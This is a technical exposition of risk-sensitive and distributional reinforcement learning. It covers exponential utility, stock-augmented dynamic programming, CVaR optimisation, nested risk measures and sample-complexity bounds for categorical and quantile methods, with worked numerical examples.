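Exponential utility survives translation because e^(−β(c+G)) = e^(−βc)e^(−βG). Past reward c multiplies the score of every action by the same positive factor and can't change their order. Let V_h(s) be the best entropic value of the reward from step h onwards, with V = 0 after the last step. Then

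V_h(s) = max_a −(1/β) ln E[e^(−β(R + V_{h+1}(S′)))].

Howard and Matheson applied dynamic programming to this goal in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). They assumed constant risk sensitivity and used value iteration for processes of finite length and policy iteration for infinite ones. The equation needs only one number per state, as the ordinary Bellman equation does, and approaches that equation as β goes to 0.

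In the two-step gamble with β = 0.1, the bet is worth 3.80, so the agent takes the 4. If the first payment was 6, the totals are 9.80 and 10, so the agent makes the same choice. The first payment is worth 2.56, so the whole gamble is worth 2.56 + 4 = 6.56. An agent with β below about 0.082 takes the bet instead, whatever the first payment was.

### What discounting changes

Discounting shrinks later gambles, and an exponential chooser is less averse to small gambles than to large ones. Hau, Petrik and colleagues (2022), in *RASR*, state the exact relation. Writing ρ_β for the entropic risk measure with parameter β,

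ρ_β(γX) = γρ_{βγ}(X).

A discounted gamble therefore has to be judged with the smaller parameter βγ. After t steps the parameter is βγᵗ, and the Bellman equation becomes

V_t(s) = max_a ρ_{βγᵗ}(R + γV_{t+1}(S′)).

Marthe and colleagues credit the method of changing the utility at each step to Chung and Sobel, who studied exponential utility for discounted rewards in 1987.

Suppose the agent chooses between the sure 4 and the bet at every step forever, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.1. The parameter is 0.1 at the first step, 0.09 at the second and 0.081 at the third. It first falls below 0.082 at the third step, so the optimal agent takes the 4 twice and then always bets. Discounted to the first step, the third choice is between a sure 3.24 and an even chance of 8.1 or 0.

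The agent must keep track of time but not past reward. Jaquette showed in *A Utility Criterion for Markov Decision Processes* (1976) that optimal policies for exponential utility need not be stationary over an infinite horizon. A program that used β = 0.1 at every step would always choose the reward of 4, and the entropic value of its discounted return would be 40, compared with 43.8 for the optimal policy.

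An endless process seems to require infinitely many value functions, one for each step, but the parameter tends to 0. After T steps the program can switch to the ordinary policy that maximises the mean. If rewards have a range of Δ, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's lemma) limits the loss to

βγ²ᵀΔ² / (8(1 − γ)²).

With Δ = 10 and the other numbers as above, this is less than 0.004 for T = 50.

If a discounted planner has to use the same functional at every step, exponential utilities no longer qualify, and the mean is the only continuous functional left. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for an agent that does not know the transition probabilities. The agent averages over the randomness of outcomes and applies a risk measure to its uncertainty about the model. Among monotone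 measures that depend only on the distribution, the Bellman equations hold only for the worst case and the best case, plus the mean if the transition probabilities are redrawn at every step. The entropic measure fails because discounting requires the measure to scale in proportion to the gamble, and CVaR fails because the measure must also be additive over independent gambles.

### What a stored distribution adds

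Marthe and colleagues conclude that storing whole return distributions does not widen the class of goals that dynamic programming can optimise. Even with exact distributions, their planner can optimise, among continuous goals, only those that need one number per state. A planner that works the same way with less information can't do better. The distributions remain useful for evaluating a fixed policy.

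The theorem requires success in every process, but particular processes can be easier. If all reward arrives at the last step, as in a game that is won or lost, there is no past reward to add, so translation doesn't matter. A program can then maximise any expected utility by treating f(R) as the final reward.

Continuity also matters, because backward planning can maximise the worst possible return even though that goal is neither the mean nor an exponential utility. It is the limit of the entropic measure as β grows, and it is not continuous, since a one-in-a-billion chance of −40 can lower it to −40. Most other discontinuous goals still cannot be optimised this way. The median, for instance, fails independence. Taking the lowest valid median, the sure 4 has a median of 4 and the bet has a median of 0, but after each is mixed evenly with a sure 10, the medians are 4 and 10, so the preference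 reverses.

The theorem also concerns static risk measures, which are applied once, to the total return. Nested risk measures, which are applied at each step, have a Bellman equation by construction, but they define a different objective. If the agent always bets in the two-step gamble, nested CVaR at level ½ is 0, the average of the worst half of first payments plus the average of the worst half of bet outcomes. Static CVaR at the same level is 3, the average of the worst half of total returns.

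Finally, the result applies to planners that use only the current state and the time. Ávila Pires and colleagues stress this limit because many more goals can be optimised when the state also includes a record of past reward.

Without such a record, exponential utilities can still serve as stand-ins for other goals. For any β > 0,

P(G ≤ T) ≤ e^(βT) E[e^(−βG)],

because e^(β(T−G)) is at least 1 whenever G ≤ T. A program can minimise the right-hand side by dynamic programming and then look for the best β. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* makes this search practical by proving that, as β varies, only finitely many policies are ever optimal. The program can compute them all and keep the one that does best on the real goal. The paper expects the bound to be tighter when rewards take many different values.

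The bound is loose for the two-step gamble, which has few values. With T = 6, the highest total that misses the target, the best bound on the probability of failure is about 0.94 for either action, while the true probability is 0.5. The search over β finds only two policies, always taking the 4 and always betting. Both ignore the first payment, so each reaches 10 at most half the time.

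## Optimising risk-sensitive goals by adding past reward to the state

Backward planning misses the best rule for reaching 10 in the two-step gamble because the agent arrives in the same state whether the first payment was 6 or 0. If the state also includes a record of past reward, the planner can choose a separate action for each case. The agent could instead remember its whole history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, while the record is a single number.

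### The stock

This record is called the stock. The agent begins with a stock c₀, which we are free to choose, and after every reward r the stock c becomes

c′ = (c + r)/γ.

Without discounting, the stock is the starting amount plus all reward so far. With discounting, dividing by γ converts past reward into the units of the next step. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent wants a return of 10, so its stock starts at −10. If it receives a reward of 1, its stock is (−10 + 1)/0.9 = −10, and it still needs a return of 10 from the next step onwards. If it receives nothing, its stock falls to −11.1, because later rewards count for less and the agent needs more of them.

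Let G be the return from the current step and G′ the return from the next. Since G = r + γG′,

c′ + G′ = (c + r + γG′)/γ = (c + G)/γ.

After t steps, the stock plus the future return equals (c₀ + G₀)/γᵗ. This is the total from the start, expressed in the units of step t, so an agent can pursue a goal about the whole total using only c + G.

To reach 10 in the two-step gamble, the agent starts with a stock of −10 and succeeds if c + G is at least 0. After the first payment, its stock is −4 or −10. At −4 the sure 4 always succeeds, and at −10 only the bet can. Backward planning finds both choices, and the probability of success is ¾.

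Ávila Pires and colleagues credit the stock to Bäuerle and Ott, who introduced it in 2011 to maximise CVaR, and note that Kreps had outlined a similar record for undiscounted rewards in 1977. Their theory extends it to a whole class of goals. They also point out that the starting stock can select the task. Suppose an agent earns 1 for every apple it collects and tries to end with c + G as close to 0 as possible. It collects three apples if it starts from −3 and two if it starts from −2, so a single computation over all stocks covers every target.

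### Value iteration and policy iteration with stock

The program stores a distribution η(s,c) of future return for every state s and stock c. A statistical functional K expresses the goal, and the agent wants the distribution of c + G to score as high as possible under K. One update of distributional value iteration has three steps:

1. For every state, stock and action, compute the distribution of R + γG′, with G′ drawn from η(S′, (c + R)/γ).
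2. Add c to every outcome and score the result with K.
3. Store the distribution of R + γG′ for the action with the highest score.

Distributional policy iteration computes the current policy's return distributions at every state and stock, switches to the highest-scoring actions, and repeats.

These procedures do not work for every K, and Ávila Pires and colleagues give three conditions on it. The first is indifference to mixtures: if a guess η scores at least as high as another guess η′ at every state and stock, it must still do so when we draw the state and stock at random. This condition includes the independence property from the impossibility theorem. Every expected utility satisfies it, because the expected utility of a mixture is the average of the expected utilities of its parts.

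With stock, the theorem's other property, translation, is unnecessary because the program adds past reward to each option before scoring it. The planner therefore also finds the rule that maximises the mean square root of the total reward.

The second condition, indifference to γ, requires that multiplying all outcomes by γ never reverses a ranking. It matters because c + G is measured in the units of the current step, while the goal concerns the total in the units of the first. An expected utility meets the condition if

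f(γx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(0)  for every x,

for some constant α > 0. For example, f(x) = min(x, 0) satisfies it with α = γ, and f(x) = −x² with α = γ². Exponential utility does not, since discounting can reverse its choice between the sure 4 and the bet.

The third condition applies only to endless discounted processes. K must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant L, the scores of any two distributions differ by at most L times the order-1 Wasserstein distance between them. An expected utility meets this condition with constant L exactly when f is never steeper than L.

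### Why the procedures work

The central step is monotonicity. Suppose η scores at least as high as η′ at every state and stock, and let the agent follow the same policy for one step before either of them. Starting with stock c, its total is

c + R + γG′ = γ(c′ + G′).

For each possible next state and stock, c′ + G′ scores at least as high under η as under η′. Indifference to mixtures means this also holds when the next state and stock are random. Indifference to γ means it then holds for γ(c′ + G′) too. So η scores at least as high as η′ one step earlier.

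Policy improvement then follows as in ordinary policy iteration. Let π′ be greedy with respect to the current policy's return distributions. Following π′ for one step and then the old policy cannot lower the score, and by monotonicity neither can following π′ for more steps before switching. If the process ends, after enough steps π′ is followed throughout. If it goes on forever, the return distributions converge to those of π′ as the number of steps grows, and Lipschitz continuity ensures that their scores converge as well.

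In a process that ends within n steps, n updates give the best possible score. For endless discounted processes, Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that the score after n updates of value iteration is below the best by at most

Lγⁿd,

where d is the largest order-1 Wasserstein distance between the initial guess and the return distributions of any policy. To see why, take any policy and replace everything after its first n steps with the initial guess. Discounting has shrunk that part n times, so the return distribution moves by at most γⁿd and the score by at most Lγⁿd. Value iteration has already found the best plan of this modified kind.

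The same bound holds for policy iteration, with the first policy's return distributions as the initial guess. For the greedy policy after n updates of value iteration, the bound has an extra term, Lγⁿe/(1 − γ), where e is the most that a single update under any policy can change the initial guess. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9, L = 1 and the initial guess is 0, then d is at most 10 and e is at most 1. After 100 updates, the greedy policy's score is within 20 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0005, of the best score.

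These guarantees apply only to scores, so the stored distributions may still alternate between tied options, as they can when an agent maximises the mean. It is unknown whether an endless discounted problem of this kind always has a best policy, so the theorem measures performance against the highest score that policies can approach.

### Which conditions are necessary

Indifference to mixtures and indifference to γ are both necessary. If K lacks either, Ávila Pires and colleagues construct a process in which a greedy policy is not optimal even though the program has the optimal return distributions. They do not know whether Lipschitz continuity is necessary, but an example with a step-function utility shows that the first two conditions are not enough for processes that never end.

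The example has a single state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 1. The goal is to maximise the probability of a positive return, so f is 1 above zero and 0 otherwise, and the stock starts at 0. With γ = 0.9, always choosing reward 1 gives a return of 10 and is optimal. Suppose value iteration starts from this optimal return. Choosing reward 0 once and reward 1 from then on gives a return of 9, which is also positive, so the two actions tie and value iteration may select reward 0. The next update may select it again, for a return of 8.1. Every stored return is positive and has the highest possible score, but the greedy policy chooses reward 0 at every step, so its actual return is 0.

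A Lipschitz utility rules this out because the score cannot jump when the return reaches its limit. For f(x) = −x², which is continuous but becomes steeper without bound, the method is not known to fail, but it has not been proved to work. This is hard to prove because an error of γⁿ in the return changes the score by about 2cγⁿ at stock c, so no single number of updates is enough for all stocks.

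| Goal | f(x), for x = c + G | Fixed length, undiscounted | Fixed length, discounted | Endless, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | x | yes | yes | yes |
| Smallest average distance from a target | −abs(x) | yes | yes | yes |
| Smallest average shortfall below a target | min(x, 0) | yes | yes | yes |
| Smallest mean squared distance from a target | −x² | yes | yes | unknown |
| Best chance of exceeding a target | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 | yes | yes | can fail |
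| Exponential utility | −e^(−βx) | yes | can fail | can fail |

### Finding the best CVaR

CVaR is missing from the table because it is not an expected utility. It also fails independence, so a program can't use it as K, and adding stock to the state does not fix this. In the two-step gamble, a stock of 6 adds 6 to the CVaR of both the sure 4 and the bet, so a program that scores c + G by CVaR chooses the sure 4 after either payment. Its total is then 4 or 10, which has a CVaR of 4 at level ½, while the best rule achieves 5.

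Bäuerle and Ott found a way round this using a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR_τ(G) = max_b ( b + (1/τ) E[min(G − b, 0)] ).

The expectation is the average shortfall below a threshold b, written as a negative number. As b rises, the expression in brackets changes at the rate 1 − P(G < b)/τ, so it grows until b reaches the τ-quantile of G. There, the shortfall comes entirely from the worst fraction τ of returns, and the expression equals the mean of those returns.

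To find the best CVaR, we maximise over both policies and b, in either order. So we can fix b first and look for the policy with the smallest average shortfall. This is the same as maximising the expected utility with f(x) = min(x, 0) and a starting stock of −b, which dynamic programming can do. Then we choose the best b.

In the two-step gamble with τ = ½, take b = 10, so the stock starts at −10:

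- After a payment of 6, the stock is −4. The sure 4 brings it to 0, with no shortfall. The bet brings it to 6 or −4, which scores −2 on average. The agent takes the 4.
- After a payment of 0, the stock is still −10. The sure 4 leaves −6. The bet leaves 0 or −10, which scores −5 on average. The agent bets.

The average score is ½ × 0 + ½ × (−5) = −2.5, so the formula gives 10 + 2 × (−2.5) = 5. Other starting stocks do worse:

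| Starting stock | Best average score | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0 | 4 |
| −6 | −1 | 4 |
| −8 | −2 | 4 |
| −10 | −2.5 | 5 |
| −12 | −4.5 | 3 |

The value is 4 for every starting stock from −4 to −8, so a search that only looks for small improvements could stop there. Ávila Pires and colleagues propose searching over an evenly spaced grid of starting stocks. The best b is a quantile of the return, so the grid only has to cover the range of possible returns. For problems of fixed length, *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) proves that using a grid with spacing δ lowers CVaR by at most (1 + 1/τ)δ/2, apart from errors in the stored distributions. At τ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 1.05.

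A related formula covers risk-seeking agents, which maximise the mean of the best fraction τ of returns. This goal suits a search for new algorithms, where one excellent result is valuable and failures do little harm. The formula now takes a minimum over b, and the best policy may have to randomise. Suppose one action always returns 1 and the other returns 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. At τ = ½, the actions score 1 and 1.2, but choosing the second with probability 5/8 and the first otherwise scores 1.5.

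### How much the distributions contribute

Storing whole distributions does not widen the class of goals that dynamic programming can optimise without stock. It barely widens the class when stock is added, because for most of the goals above, a redesigned reward lets the program store just one number for each combination of state and stock.

Suppose f satisfies f(γx) = αf(x) + (1 − α)f(0). Replace the reward at each step with

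αf(c′) − f(c) + (1 − α)f(0),

and discount by α instead of γ. When we add up n of these rewards, each f(c′) cancels against the next step's f(c), which leaves

αⁿf(cₙ) + (1 − αⁿ)f(0) − f(c₀) = f(γⁿcₙ) − f(c₀).

The quantity γⁿcₙ is the starting stock plus the discounted reward so far. If f is Lipschitz or the process ends, the sum of the new rewards therefore approaches f(c₀ + G) − f(c₀). Since f(c₀) is fixed, an agent that maximises the mean of this sum also maximises the expected utility.

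In the two-step gamble, α = 1 and each new reward is the change in f(c). With f(x) = min(x, 0) and a starting stock of −10, an agent that receives 6 and then 4 earns new rewards of 6 and 4, totalling 10. If it receives 0 and bets, it earns 10 or 0, an average of 5. The mean over both branches is ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5, and adding f(c₀) = −10 gives −2.5, as before.

Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that this reduction is possible only for goals that are expected utilities and are indifferent to γ. They also prove that every Lipschitz functional that is indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility. In infinite-horizon discounted problems, their conditions therefore cover only goals that ordinary dynamic programming can also optimise with the new reward. They leave open whether distributions could help with non-Lipschitz goals.

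In undiscounted problems of fixed length, the goal of never having a negative return is an exception to this reduction. Here K is 1 if the probability of a negative return is zero, and 0 otherwise. K is indifferent to mixtures, because a mixture avoids losses exactly when all its parts do, but it is not an expected utility, because it gives a 1% chance of a loss the same value as a certain loss.

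Even for this goal, a program can find a good policy without computing return distributions. It can store one bit for each pair of state and stock, recording whether the agent can still avoid a loss. The bit is "yes" if some action leads only to next pairs that are also marked "yes". Maximising the probability of a total of at least 0 also works, because the policy that does so reaches probability 1 whenever any policy can. The theorem shows only that no redesigned reward ranks all policies the same way as this goal.

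Distributions are more useful when the goal may change, because redesigned rewards require new values for each new goal. A program that has stored the return distributions of several policies can score them all under a new goal without recomputing anything. It can also combine them by following, at each state and stock, the policy that scores best there. By the policy improvement argument, the combined policy is at least as good as each of the originals, provided the new goal meets the conditions.

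### A denser reward for CVaR

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, reach the same kind of redesigned reward from a problem in Bäuerle and Ott's method. That method stores the best average score v(s,c) and updates it by

v(s,c) = max_a γE[v(S′, c′)].

This equation has no reward term. Reward affects v only by changing the stock, and the size of the shortfall enters only through the shape of v at very negative stocks. The zero function satisfies the equation, and Muni and colleagues prove that it is the only bounded solution. The correct solution is unbounded, since the shortfall grows without limit as the stock falls. A program that starts from the usual first guess of zero therefore stays there. Bäuerle and Ott's proof avoids this by restricting the initial guess to functions of the right shape, but a neural network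 may not keep that shape during learning.

The distributional version instead avoids the problem by storing the return and computing min(c + G, 0) afterwards, so even an initial guess of zero return gives a function of c with the right shape, min(c, 0).

Muni and colleagues store v(s,c) − min(c, 0) instead of v(s,c). If rewards have size at most r_max, this difference never exceeds r_max/(1 − γ) in size. Its update has a reward at every step,

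min(c + r, 0) − min(c, 0),

which is the redesigned reward above for f(x) = min(x, 0) and α = γ. The new update is a contraction with factor γ on all bounded functions, so any bounded first guess leads to the correct solution. An agent that learns from experience also gets feedback at each step instead of having to work backwards from a distant shortfall.

The stock is a continuous number, so a program still has to round it to a grid. Muni and colleagues show that it can ignore stocks beyond ±r_max/(1 − γ). Above that range no shortfall is possible, and below it the agent always falls short, so the stored difference no longer changes. If no reward is positive, which one can arrange by subtracting a constant from every reward, rounding the stock down always gives too low a value and rounding it up too high a value. The two computations therefore bracket the true answer. With grid spacing Δ,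 each bound on CVaR at level τ is off by at most

γΔ / ((1 − γ)τ).

For γ = 0.9, rewards between −1 and 0, and τ = 0.1, a grid spacing of 0.01 requires about 2,000 points per state and guarantees an error of at most 0.9. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take about 180,000 points per state, though the actual error may be much smaller than the bound. One computation is enough for all risk levels, because τ is used only to choose the starting stock at the end.

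### Nested risk measures

Nested risk measures have a Bellman equation by construction, so they don't need the stock and require only one number per state. Benyamine and colleagues list nested risk measures and extra state as two ways around their impossibility result for unknown transition probabilities.

A nested measure is consistent over time, meaning that a plan that is best at the start is still best later by the same measure. Static CVaR lacks this property. In the two-step gamble, the best plan at level ½ includes betting after a payment of 0. If the agent recomputed CVaR at level ½ then, it would get 4 for the sure payment and 0 for the bet, so it would abandon the plan. To carry out the plan, it has to keep the threshold of 10 that it chose at the start.

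The nested value is consistent, but it depends on when the agent learns each outcome as well as on the total. If both payments in the two-step gamble arrived in a single step, with the same probabilities for the total, the nested CVaR of always betting would rise from 0 to the static value of 3.

The difference between static and nested CVaR grows with the number of steps. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin 100 times and earns 1 for each head. Static CVaR at level ½ is the mean of the worst half of totals, which is about 46. Nested CVaR at the same level is 0, because the worst half of each toss is a tail, even though a run of 100 tails has a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Muni and colleagues describe nested policies as harder to interpret and often too conservative. That criticism applies if the goal is to limit bad totals. An agent that must meet a risk limit again at each step has a reason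 to use the nested measure, since a policy that optimises static CVaR can take a gamble that breaks the limit halfway through.

A program that learns return distributions and then picks the action with the highest CVaR may achieve neither goal. Muni and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Lim and Malik for this. In the two-step gamble, the greedy and nested rules both always take the 4 and reach a static CVaR of 4.

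### Adding the risk level to the state

In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed adding the risk level to the state instead. The worst half of all outcomes may contain most of the outcomes from one next state and few from another, so each next state needs its own level. For a fixed policy, the correct levels are those that give the lowest total, and a recursion over states and levels computes CVaR exactly. According to Muni and colleagues, Hau and colleagues (2023) and Godbout and Durand (2025) showed that the same recursion fails when it is also used to choose actions.

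A small variation on the gamble shows why. Half the time the agent receives 7, and half the time it chooses between the sure 4 and the bet. If it takes the 4, CVaR at level ½ is 4. If it bets, the worst half of outcomes is split equally between 0 and 7, so CVaR is 3.5. Choosing at random gives a value in between, so the best possible value is 4.

The recursion gives 4.5. It finds the best action for each risk level and then looks for the levels that make the result lowest. At level 5/6, the 4 and the bet both have a CVaR of 4, while below that level the 4 is better and above it the bet is. The lowest result combines the worst 5/6 of the choice branch with the worst 1/6 of the other, for

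5/6 × 4 + 1/6 × 7 = 4.5.

No policy achieves this. The worst level for the agent is 1 if it takes the 4 and ½ if it bets, but the recursion fixes a single level before the agent chooses its action. The two actions tie at that level, so the program may also select the bet, the worse action. Using the stock avoids this problem because both optimisations are then maximisations, which we can do in either order.

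### Other ways of discounting

Indifference to γ excludes some natural goals, such as exponential utility with discounted rewards. Moghimi and colleagues remove this condition for problems of fixed length by letting the policy depend on time as well as stock. They allow any positive discount weights d₀ = 1, d₁, d₂, … that never increase, and replace γ in the stock update with the ratio dₜ₊₁/dₜ. The total seen from the start is then

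c₀ + G₀ = dₜ(cₜ + Gₜ).

A program that tracks the time step t can multiply the total by dₜ to score it in its original units. Backward planning then requires only indifference to mixtures, but the program must store separate distributions for each step.

This also covers hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists use to describe impatience. With dₜ = 1/(1 + t), delaying an immediate reward by one step halves its value, but delaying a reward from step 9 to step 10 reduces its value by only an eleventh. An agent with these weights prefers a reward of 1 now to 1.1 at the next step, yet prefers 1.1 after 366 steps to 1 after 365. No fixed γ produces both preferences.

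Changing the discount weights can move risk-neutral and cautious agents in opposite directions. Moghimi and colleagues show this in a grid with six destinations. The nearest gives a reward of 40 or 0 with equal probability, and the farthest gives 40 or 30. Compared with a fixed γ of 0.8, hyperbolic weights lead an agent that maximises the mean to choose a nearer destination, but lead two agents with exponential utility to choose farther ones. Hyperbolic weights fall faster at first and more slowly afterwards, which gives distant, safer rewards more weight.

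In problems that never end, the ratio of successive hyperbolic weights approaches 1 and the contraction argument fails. Moghimi and colleagues therefore cap the ratio below 1 from some step onwards. They also propose approximating the hyperbolic weights by a sum of exponential ones, with a separate return distribution for each discount factor. Their program adds these distributions quantile by quantile, as if the returns were always low or high together. This gives the correct mean, but it can exaggerate the spread of the total and so make a risk-averse agent too cautious.

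What happens to caution late in an endless process depends on the utility. Discounting leaves only a narrow range of totals still possible, and a smooth, strictly increasing utility is almost a straight line over such a range. Moghimi and colleagues prove that the agent's ranking of actions then approaches the ranking by the mean. For the entropic risk measure, switching to the best policy for the mean at step T costs at most

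βΔ²D² / 8,

where Δ is the range of a single reward and D is the sum of all discount weights from step T onwards. With ordinary discounting, D = γᵀ/(1 − γ), which gives the bound from the previous section.

The utility for CVaR has a kink at 0 and is flat above it, so the agent can become indifferent instead. Suppose the two-step gamble starts with a stock of −4 and the first payment is 6. The stock is now 2, and neither the sure 4 nor the bet can bring it below 0. Both options score 0, but the bet's mean is 1 higher, so a program that breaks ties by the mean takes the bet and increases its expected reward without lowering its score.

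## Statistical theory: how many samples a return distribution needs

The updates so far use the transition probabilities, which a learning program rarely knows. It has data instead: in state s it received a reward r and moved to s′. Temporal-difference (TD) learning replaces the full update with a small correction after each such transition. For mean returns, the correction is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

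where the step size α, between 0 and 1, controls how far one observation can move the estimate. The categorical and quantile representations each have a version of this rule.

### Learning from one transition at a time

Categorical TD learning treats the observed transition as if it were the only possible one. It scales and shifts the distribution stored at s′, projects the result onto the fixed locations, and mixes it into the distribution stored at s with weight α. In the coin example, take locations 0, 1 and 2, stored probabilities (¼, ½, ¼) and α = 0.1, and suppose the coin shows heads. The outcomes are then 1, 1½ and 2, and splitting the middle one gives (0, ½, ½). The new estimate is

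0.9 × (¼, ½, ¼) + 0.1 × (0, ½, ½) = (0.225, 0.5, 0.275).

Tails would have given (0.275, 0.5, 0.225). The two corrections cancel on average, because (¼, ½, ¼) is the categorical fixed point.

Heads raised the mean from 1 to 1.05, and classical TD would have done the same, since 1 + 0.1 × (1.5 − 1) = 1.05. Mixing and splitting both preserve means, so if no outcome leaves the range, a categorical program that keeps a separate entry for each state computes exactly the same means as a classical one from the same data.

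Quantile TD learning moves each stored location θᵢ up or down according to its level τᵢ:

θᵢ ← θᵢ + α[τᵢ − (fraction of the targets r + γθⱼ′ that lie below θᵢ)],

where the θⱼ′ are the locations stored at s′. With two atoms at 0.5 and 1.5, heads gives the targets 1.25 and 1.75. Neither lies below 0.5, so the first atom moves up by 0.1 × ¼, to 0.525. One of the two lies below 1.5, so the second moves up by 0.1 × (¾ − ½), to 1.525. Tails would have moved both atoms down by the same amount.

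Categorical TD and quantile TD both converge with probability 1 for a fixed policy, provided the program keeps visiting every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Rowland, Bellemare and colleagues proved this for categorical TD in 2018. Its sampled update is linear in the stored probabilities and correct on average, so it behaves like a noisy contraction. The quantile update is harder to analyse because it jumps whenever a target crosses a stored location. Rowland, Munos and colleagues proved in 2023 that the locations approach the set of fixed points that the different conventions for choosing quantiles allow. In the coin example, that set has more than one member, so two runs can converge to different locations.

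### Drawing samples from any state

Convergence in the limit doesn't establish how much data is enough. Most of the theory on that question assumes a generative model, a simulator that the learner can start in any state any number of times, which removes the difficulty of reaching rare states. The learner draws N next states from each state, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and computes the return distributions of the resulting process.

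Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that returns lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation and Inference in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an order-1 Wasserstein error of at most ε in every state requires no more than about

N = 1/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴)

draws per state and action, ignoring constants and logarithms. Higher orders are more expensive. For order 2 their bound is 1/(ε⁴(1 − γ)⁶), because misplacing a small probability δ by a distance L costs δL at order 1 but √δ L at order 2.

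They also gave a lower bound with (1 − γ)³ in place of (1 − γ)⁴, and conjectured that this lower bound is tight. At γ = 0.99 the two bounds differ by a factor of 100. Their method also stores the exact return distributions of the estimated process, which soon exhausts memory.

*Near-Minimax-Optimal Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* closes the gap with an algorithm that runs in finite memory. It uses the categorical format but finds the fixed point directly instead of repeating updates. The projected update is linear in the cumulative probabilities F₁, …, F_m at the m locations, so the fixed point solves a system of linear equations. Setting every F to zero also solves it, so the algorithm first fixes F_m = 1, which leaves one solution. For the coin with locations 0, 1 and 2, the equations are

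F₁ = ¼F₁ + ¼F₂ and F₂ = ½ + ¼F₁ + ¼F₂,

and the solution, F₁ = ¼ and F₂ = ¾, gives the probabilities (¼, ½, ¼) at once.

About 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³) draws per state, again up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the result within ε of the true return distribution in every state with high probability. The grid must have at least 4/(ε²(1 − γ)²) + 1 locations, but making it finer than that does not require more draws. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, which is 1% of the range of returns, the formulas give a million draws per state and 40,001 locations. For γ = 0.9 and the same relative accuracy (ε = 0.1), they give 100,000 draws per state and the same number of locations.

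### Why one factor of 1/(1 − γ) disappears

Bounding the sampling error in one Bellman update and multiplying by 1/(1 − γ), since the same error could recur at every step, gives a loose bound on the total error. It amounts to assuming that every step is as uncertain as the worst one. For means, Sobel's variance formula shows that this is impossible. The variances contributed by the individual steps, suitably discounted, add up to the variance of the return, which is limited because the return lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

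The proof for distributions needs a similar formula for cumulative distribution functions. Repeatedly applying the categorical update, with a single randomly drawn next state each time instead of the average over next states, produces a random cumulative distribution function whose mean is the categorical fixed point. Its squared Cramér distance from that mean is at most 1/(1 − γ), since the functions stay between 0 and 1 over an interval of that length. The contributions of individual steps therefore add up to at most about 2/(1 − γ), compared with 1/(1 − γ)² in the simple argument. This gives a bound of 1/(ε²(1 − γ)²) draws for Cramér error, and converting to Wasserstein error adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

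The matching lower bound follows from a lower bound for estimating mean returns. Azar and colleagues showed in 2013 that some processes require about 1/(ε²(1 − γ)³) draws per state to estimate the mean returns to within ε. Estimating the return distributions to within ε in order-1 Wasserstein distance also gives the means to within ε, so it requires at least as many draws, and by the upper bound not many more.

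The comparison is between worst cases, and it depends on the distance used to measure error. An order-1 Wasserstein error of ε still allows an error of 20ε in CVaR at level 0.05. The comparison also covers data but not computing time. A general-purpose solver needs time proportional to the cube of the product of the number of states and the number of locations, although many of the coefficients are often zero, which makes solving faster.

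The same paper compares the algorithm with quantile dynamic programming on small simulated processes. The quantile method was generally more accurate with a low discount factor and few atoms, because it can adjust the atoms' locations. It also did particularly well in nearly deterministic processes. The categorical method was usually faster, and more accurate when the discount factor was high or there were many atoms.

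### Rates for quantile representations

*Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Peng and Zhang, 2026) studies the quantile fixed point computed from n draws of reward and next state for each state and action. With m atoms, the largest error of any atom is at most a constant times √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. This error is relative to the quantile fixed point of the true process, so it does not include the projection error.

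The analysis assumes that rewards have a continuous density that is positive between 0 and 1. At each end of this range, the density must either stay above some positive number or fall to zero smoothly and steadily. A further technical condition rules out certain coincidences between atoms and the ends of the reward range. The coin example fails the first assumption, as does any game with whole-number scores.

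The density matters because a quantile's error is roughly the error in the estimated probability divided by the density at that quantile. Suppose the process ends after one reward, whose cumulative distribution function is x⁴. With 10,000 draws, the median has a typical error of 0.002. The lowest of 100 quantiles, at level 0.005, has an error of about 0.009 because rewards are sparse there.

Since each atom has a weight of only 1/m, a few inaccurate ones need not spoil the whole distribution. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this averaging is enough:

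| Reward density at the ends of its range | Wasserstein order p | Error bound, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above a positive number | all, including infinite | 1/√n |
| Falls steadily to zero | 1 to 2 | 1/√n |
| Falls steadily to zero | above 2 | m^(1/2 − 1/p)/√n |

Only the last bound grows with the number of atoms, m. A two-state example shows that this growth is sometimes unavoidable. Its reward density has infinitely many deep dips near the end of its range, and for certain values of m the lowest quantile falls into a dip, where no method can estimate it well.

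The constants in these bounds depend on the process and can be very large if the density is low where it matters. The theorems therefore show how the error shrinks with more data but, unlike the categorical theorem, do not give a sample size that is sufficient for every process with a given γ.

### Confidence intervals

Cheng and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of atoms m, the errors in the estimated return distribution, multiplied by √n, approach a normal distribution as the sample size n grows. They also prove that no regular estimator has a smaller spread in the limit. These results give standard confidence intervals for the mean of any smooth function of the return. However, their bound on the distance from normality is proportional to m^(13/4)/n^(1/4). With 100 atoms, and ignoring constants, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds 10²⁶. The normal approximation may well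 be accurate at much smaller n, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

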